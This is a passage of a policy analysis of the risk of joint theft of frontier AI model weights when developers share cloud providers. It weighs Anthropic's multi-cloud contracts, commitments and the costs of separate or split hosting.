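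Anthropic would also count only its own share of the damage. Suppose a joint theft does $300 billion of harm, of which $50 billion falls on Anthropic and the rest on other developers, their customers and the public. Cutting the chance of that theft by one percentage point is worth $3 billion a year to everyone together, but only $500 million to Anthropic, which would be paying $1.12 billion for it. A sensible company might turn that down even though the world would gain. A later RAND study found that oversight bodies in other industries, such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, had imposed common security standards because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate protection.

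## What it would cost to divide developers among providers

If each leading developer used a different provider, a breach of one provider could no longer expose them all. But separating them would be very expensive. If Anthropic moved everything to a single hyperscaler today, it would still be bound by contracts worth at least $154.9 billion with the other two. Keeping only its best unreleased models in one place would cost far less.

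### Three alternatives to overlapping hosting

Under exclusive hosting, each developer would use one provider, and no two leading developers would use the same one. Alternatively, each developer could move into data centres run for it alone. Developers could also split their hosting by model, keeping the most capable unreleased weights at one site and selling released models through many clouds as they do now.

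The table applies the earlier three-developer example to these arrangements, with the same 2% chance of a breach and 2% chance of downtime at each provider or site.

| Arrangement | One developer's yearly risk of theft | Two or more robbed | Time offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping hosting, all with all three | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| Exclusive hosting | 2% | 0.12% | 2% |
| One data centre per developer | 2% to 5.9% | 0.12% to 1% | 2% |
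| Split by model: unreleased weights | 2% | 0.12% | 2%, affecting staff only |
| Split by model: released models | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0.0008% |

Complete separation isn't possible among the hyperscalers because each has its own models. The most natural division would leave Gemini with Google, OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon, so that a breach of one provider would reach at most one of the three leading developers.

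The ranges for single-developer data centres allow for a less experienced operator. At the upper end, the site is about three times as easy to breach as a hyperscaler. Even then, the developer is no more likely to lose its weights than under full overlap, and two or more thefts in a year are about a sixth as likely.

The outage figures overstate how much reliability developers would lose, since much of their real downtime comes from their own software. A developer with one provider could also use several of that provider's regions, which would protect against a fire or power cut but not against a fault in the provider's login system.

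Splitting each developer's models among providers reduces the risk of joint theft of the top models only if developers choose different providers for them. If OpenAI and Anthropic both kept their unreleased models with Microsoft, a thief could target Microsoft to steal both.

### Anthropic's spending commitments

Anthropic's filings give unusually detailed terms for its computing contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimums for the three hyperscalers from the 2 November version. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) confirms that Google's minimum rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in that version. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, *Fortune*, 2026) reported that Anthropic had pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft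 and SpaceX, which is the sum of the October figures for the four companies.

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for capacity it hasn't delivered |
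| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the exit terms. Anthropic owes the hyperscalers minimum payments "regardless of actual usage" and must make up any shortfall with Google and Amazon. It could leave the SpaceX deals by about the end of June 2027, so the $120.5 billion is a maximum. SpaceX can also cancel, so it is a poor choice as a developer's only provider.

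*Anthropic披露巨额算力采购承诺* (2026), from the Chinese business daily 每经网, lists commitments to smaller suppliers of up to $44.6 billion for Nscale and about $41.3 billion for Lambda, both payable as the capacity arrives. By 10 November, Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations came to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The lower totals that circulated in October counted different parts of these obligations.

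An intrusion at Google or Amazon wouldn't necessarily let Anthropic leave. Anthropic would need the provider to have broken its contract, and a skilled spy can get past a provider that kept every promise. It's also unclear how a provider would "fix" the theft of a model. Whether Anthropic could leave depends on the security terms, which are unpublished.

If Anthropic nevertheless moved everything to Amazon, its contracts with Google and Microsoft would still commit it to spend $166.2 billion, or about $23.2 billion a year when Sean spreads each contract's minimum evenly over its term. By comparison, Anthropic's share sale in November raised about $79 billion before fees, at the price and share count announced in Anthropic (2026). If the capacity at Google and Microsoft sat idle and the move cut the yearly chance of joint theft by one percentage point, a joint theft would have to do more than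 $2.3 trillion of damage for the move to pay for itself.

That is close to the worst case. Anthropic has promised to pay for computing, but the published terms don't oblige it to put any particular model on the machines it pays for. It could use them for smaller models or for processing data, and it might be able to negotiate a release from the commitment. Waiting would also reduce the cost, since the Google and Microsoft contracts both end in 2033. Dividing developers among providers costs much less when they sign contracts than halfway through them.

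### Scarce chips and the software that runs on them

Even without those contracts, one provider might not have enough chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's capacity at 5 gigawatts in 2026 and more than 15 in 2028, which would exceed all of Microsoft Azure's capacity in 2023. Anthropic told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and arranges computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*.

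Getting chips faster is expensive. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter, about half of its computing bill, on short-term contracts, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable long-term capacity. A developer that moved to one provider in a hurry would probably have to buy a lot of capacity at such prices.

A developer might also have to rewrite software. AI chips from different makers need different low-level code, and a model that runs well on one may run slowly, or not at all, on another until engineers adapt it. Anthropic's software for assigning work to different makers' chips, which now include AMD's, took "years of significant investment", Forlini reports. No public source gives the cost of this work.

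Anthropic's software already runs on more than one kind of chip, so it could move to any hyperscaler more easily than a developer whose software suits only one. But if it used only Amazon, its work on Google's TPUs would be largely wasted, and it could no longer shift jobs to the cheapest provider. A developer that relied on Nvidia's chips would lose less, because all three hyperscalers rent them out.

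General studies of using several clouds don't help much in estimating these costs. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, has, for example, compared the cost of running a simple web application in one location and in several. In such a comparison, the owner could run the whole application in one place and pays extra for a second location so that the application survives a failure.

Anthropic uses several clouds partly because no single one has met its demand, and it has work for every chip it can get. Moving to one cloud could therefore raise its costs, whereas the same move would usually cut a website's costs. A frontier developer also has to book a large cluster more than a year ahead, while a website's owner can rent more ordinary servers within minutes.

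Fees for moving data matter much less for weights than for many web services. A common list price for data leaving a cloud is nine cents a gigabyte. At that price, copying out a model the size of Kimi K3 would cost about $140, which is less than the cost of renting one of Amazon's eight-chip B200 machines for an hour and a half.

### Sales through a provider's catalogue

Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) gives the same share for January to September. At the third quarter's rate of sales, 48% of Anthropic's revenue would be $32.6 billion a year.

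If Anthropic left two of the three catalogues, which together accounted for two thirds of those sales, and a quarter of that business went to competitors, Anthropic would lose about $5.4 billion a year. The loss could come quickly because, as Kahn points out, many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

But a developer can sell a model through a provider's catalogue without running it on that provider's machines, as with Fable 5.2 in Microsoft's Foundry. Under exclusive hosting, Anthropic could still sell through all three catalogues and would mainly lose customers who insist that their own cloud process their data. The providers that don't host the models might object, since they would earn commission on the sales but no rent for the chips.

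### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic is already trying something close to single-developer data centres. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated buildings that other companies run. Global Data Center Hub reports that the first building opened this year, and that the filing names Fluidstack as a company that develops and operates such sites.

Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest, or about $25 billion a year. The total may be higher, as 每经网 gives $161.2 billion for Anthropic's five-year equipment leases from the chip company Broadcom. Some agreements for power and buildings last 20 years, with no cap on the fuel costs that Anthropic must cover. Broadcom also offers $42 billion in financing towards the rent (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The 9% interest compounds,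 so an unpaid debt would double in about eight years.

Most of the $125.2 billion would go on computing in any case, so the cost of separation is only the difference in cost between a dedicated site and the same chips in a cloud. Anthropic expects the dedicated sites to be cheaper in the long run. Its stated motive is to depend less on suppliers that are also its competitors. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* describes negotiations for up to another gigawatt with the same aim.

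Anthropic Direct offers promising but incomplete protection against joint theft. An intruder in Google's or Microsoft's administration systems shouldn't be able to get into a building that neither company runs. However, the operator's staff and systems replace the provider's as a possible route to the weights. If the same operator also ran sites for OpenAI, one breach could again expose both developers' weights to theft.

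Cloud and chip companies have supported part of the building programme with money or credit, according to Global Data Center Hub. Baltimore Star's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* described talks in June about financial support from Google. Google's TPUs are a more direct link than a financial guarantee, which gives nobody access to the weights. A flaw in the TPUs' design or firmware could affect both Anthropic's buildings and Google's own.

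The bigger problem is that Anthropic isn't leaving the hyperscalers. If it copies a model to a Direct site and also keeps it in all three clouds, a thief has four places to try, and the yearly risk of theft rises from 5.9% to 7.8% on the earlier figures. Dedicated sites reduce the risk only for weights that Anthropic keeps nowhere else.

### Keeping only the best models in one place

A developer with a dedicated site could reserve the site for its most capable unreleased models. It would keep selling older models through the clouds, so it could still use the capacity it has promised to buy and would lose few customers.

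The site would have to be large, but it would not need to host all of a developer's internal work. Kahn reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, while Global Data Center Hub puts total spending on computing and infrastructure at $8.9 billion. If those figures are comparable, nearly three quarters of the spending went on research, training and other internal work. Much research uses small or outdated models that a spy would have little reason to steal, and these could stay in the clouds. The protected site would need to host only the final stages of the largest training runs, their checkpoints and the finished models awaiting release.

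The main cost would come from lost flexibility, because Anthropic couldn't send a secret training run to whichever provider had spare chips that month. If this forced it to buy a tenth of its computing at short notice and pay 50% more for it, that would cost about $2 billion a year at the third quarter's rate of spending. This is less than a tenth of the $23.2 billion for moving everything to Amazon. The 50% is a guess, because Anthropic hasn't disclosed the premium.

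| Cost to Anthropic | Amazon only | Anthropic Direct only | Split by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts with hyperscalers it would no longer use | $166.2 billion | $276.2 billion | None, if other work fills the capacity |
| Sales at risk | Customers who need Google or Microsoft to process their data | Customers who need any hyperscaler to do so | Few |
| Adapting software | Work on TPUs largely wasted | Depends on the chips it leases | Needed only for the protected site's chips |
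| New capacity | Enough to replace Google and Microsoft | Enough to replace all three | Enough for the largest secret training runs |

The protection would end on the day of release, when copies went out to the clouds. It would still cover the period when a model is worth most to a thief, because nobody else has anything as good. Models that go to a few selected customers are an awkward middle case. Anthropic's limited-access Mythos 5.2, for example, runs on machines that Google operates, and keeping it at one site would mean asking those customers to connect to that site instead.

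### Why a developer has little reason to go first

Overlapping hosting brings a developer chips, customers and often money. According to Zinner, Google has offered Anthropic up to $20 billion in further financing, and Amazon has offered up to $15 billion. Amazon's financing comes in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity under their commercial agreements. Anthropic therefore gets more money as it expands its commercial relationship with Amazon, regardless of the effect on the risk of joint theft.

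If only one developer left, it would also do little for everyone else. If one of the three developers in the full-overlap example moved to a separate site, its own yearly risk would fall from 5.9% to 2%, and the chance that all three were robbed would fall from 5.9% to 0.12%. But the chance that at least two were robbed would remain 5.9%, because the other two would still share every provider.

Whether overlap is worthwhile for the world as a whole depends heavily on how likely a breach is. Suppose overlap earns each of the three developers an extra $3 billion a year, a theft costs the victim $50 billion, and a joint theft does another $250 billion of harm to other people. If each provider has a 2% yearly chance of a breach, the added risk costs each developer about $1.9 billion a year, so all three choose to overlap. Together they gain about $3 billion a year, while everyone else loses about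 $14 billion. If the chance of a breach is only 0.2%, the developers gain about $8 billion a year and everyone else loses about $1.5 billion, so overlap is worthwhile.

Nobody knows which of those cases is closer to the truth. In the more dangerous one, developers would need either an agreement among themselves or a rule from a regulator. Competitors that met to decide who would buy from which supplier could easily face problems under competition law, even if their purpose was security. A regulator could avoid this by requiring developers to keep their most capable unreleased weights apart from one another's, while letting each choose its own site.

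### Would exclusive hosting give providers too much power?

A developer that depends on one provider has little power to negotiate prices and no alternative if the provider takes the chips for its own models. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in July 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched provider each year, and it blamed technical barriers and fees for moving data out. After examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned in January 2025 that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch and could give cloud companies sensitive information about a competitor.

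The British evidence is about ordinary customers, and frontier developers are much better at moving between clouds. OpenAI went from one hyperscaler's catalogue to all three in about six months. The American warning is more relevant and counts strongly against forcing a whole company into one hyperscaler, because Anthropic would then be buying all its computing from a competitor that also owns part of Anthropic.

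Although Anthropic uses three hyperscalers, it has already committed to spending with all of them into the 2030s and can't threaten to take that money elsewhere. Its bargaining power comes mainly from the capacity it has yet to buy and from being able to run its models on whatever chips are available. It would keep both advantages if it moved only its unreleased weights.

Easier switching would also make exclusive hosting less risky for a developer, which could use one provider at a time and leave if the terms got worse. For frontier models, easier switching would require spare chips and software that runs on several kinds of chip. Lower fees for moving data, a common demand in competition cases, would save a developer about $140 per copy.
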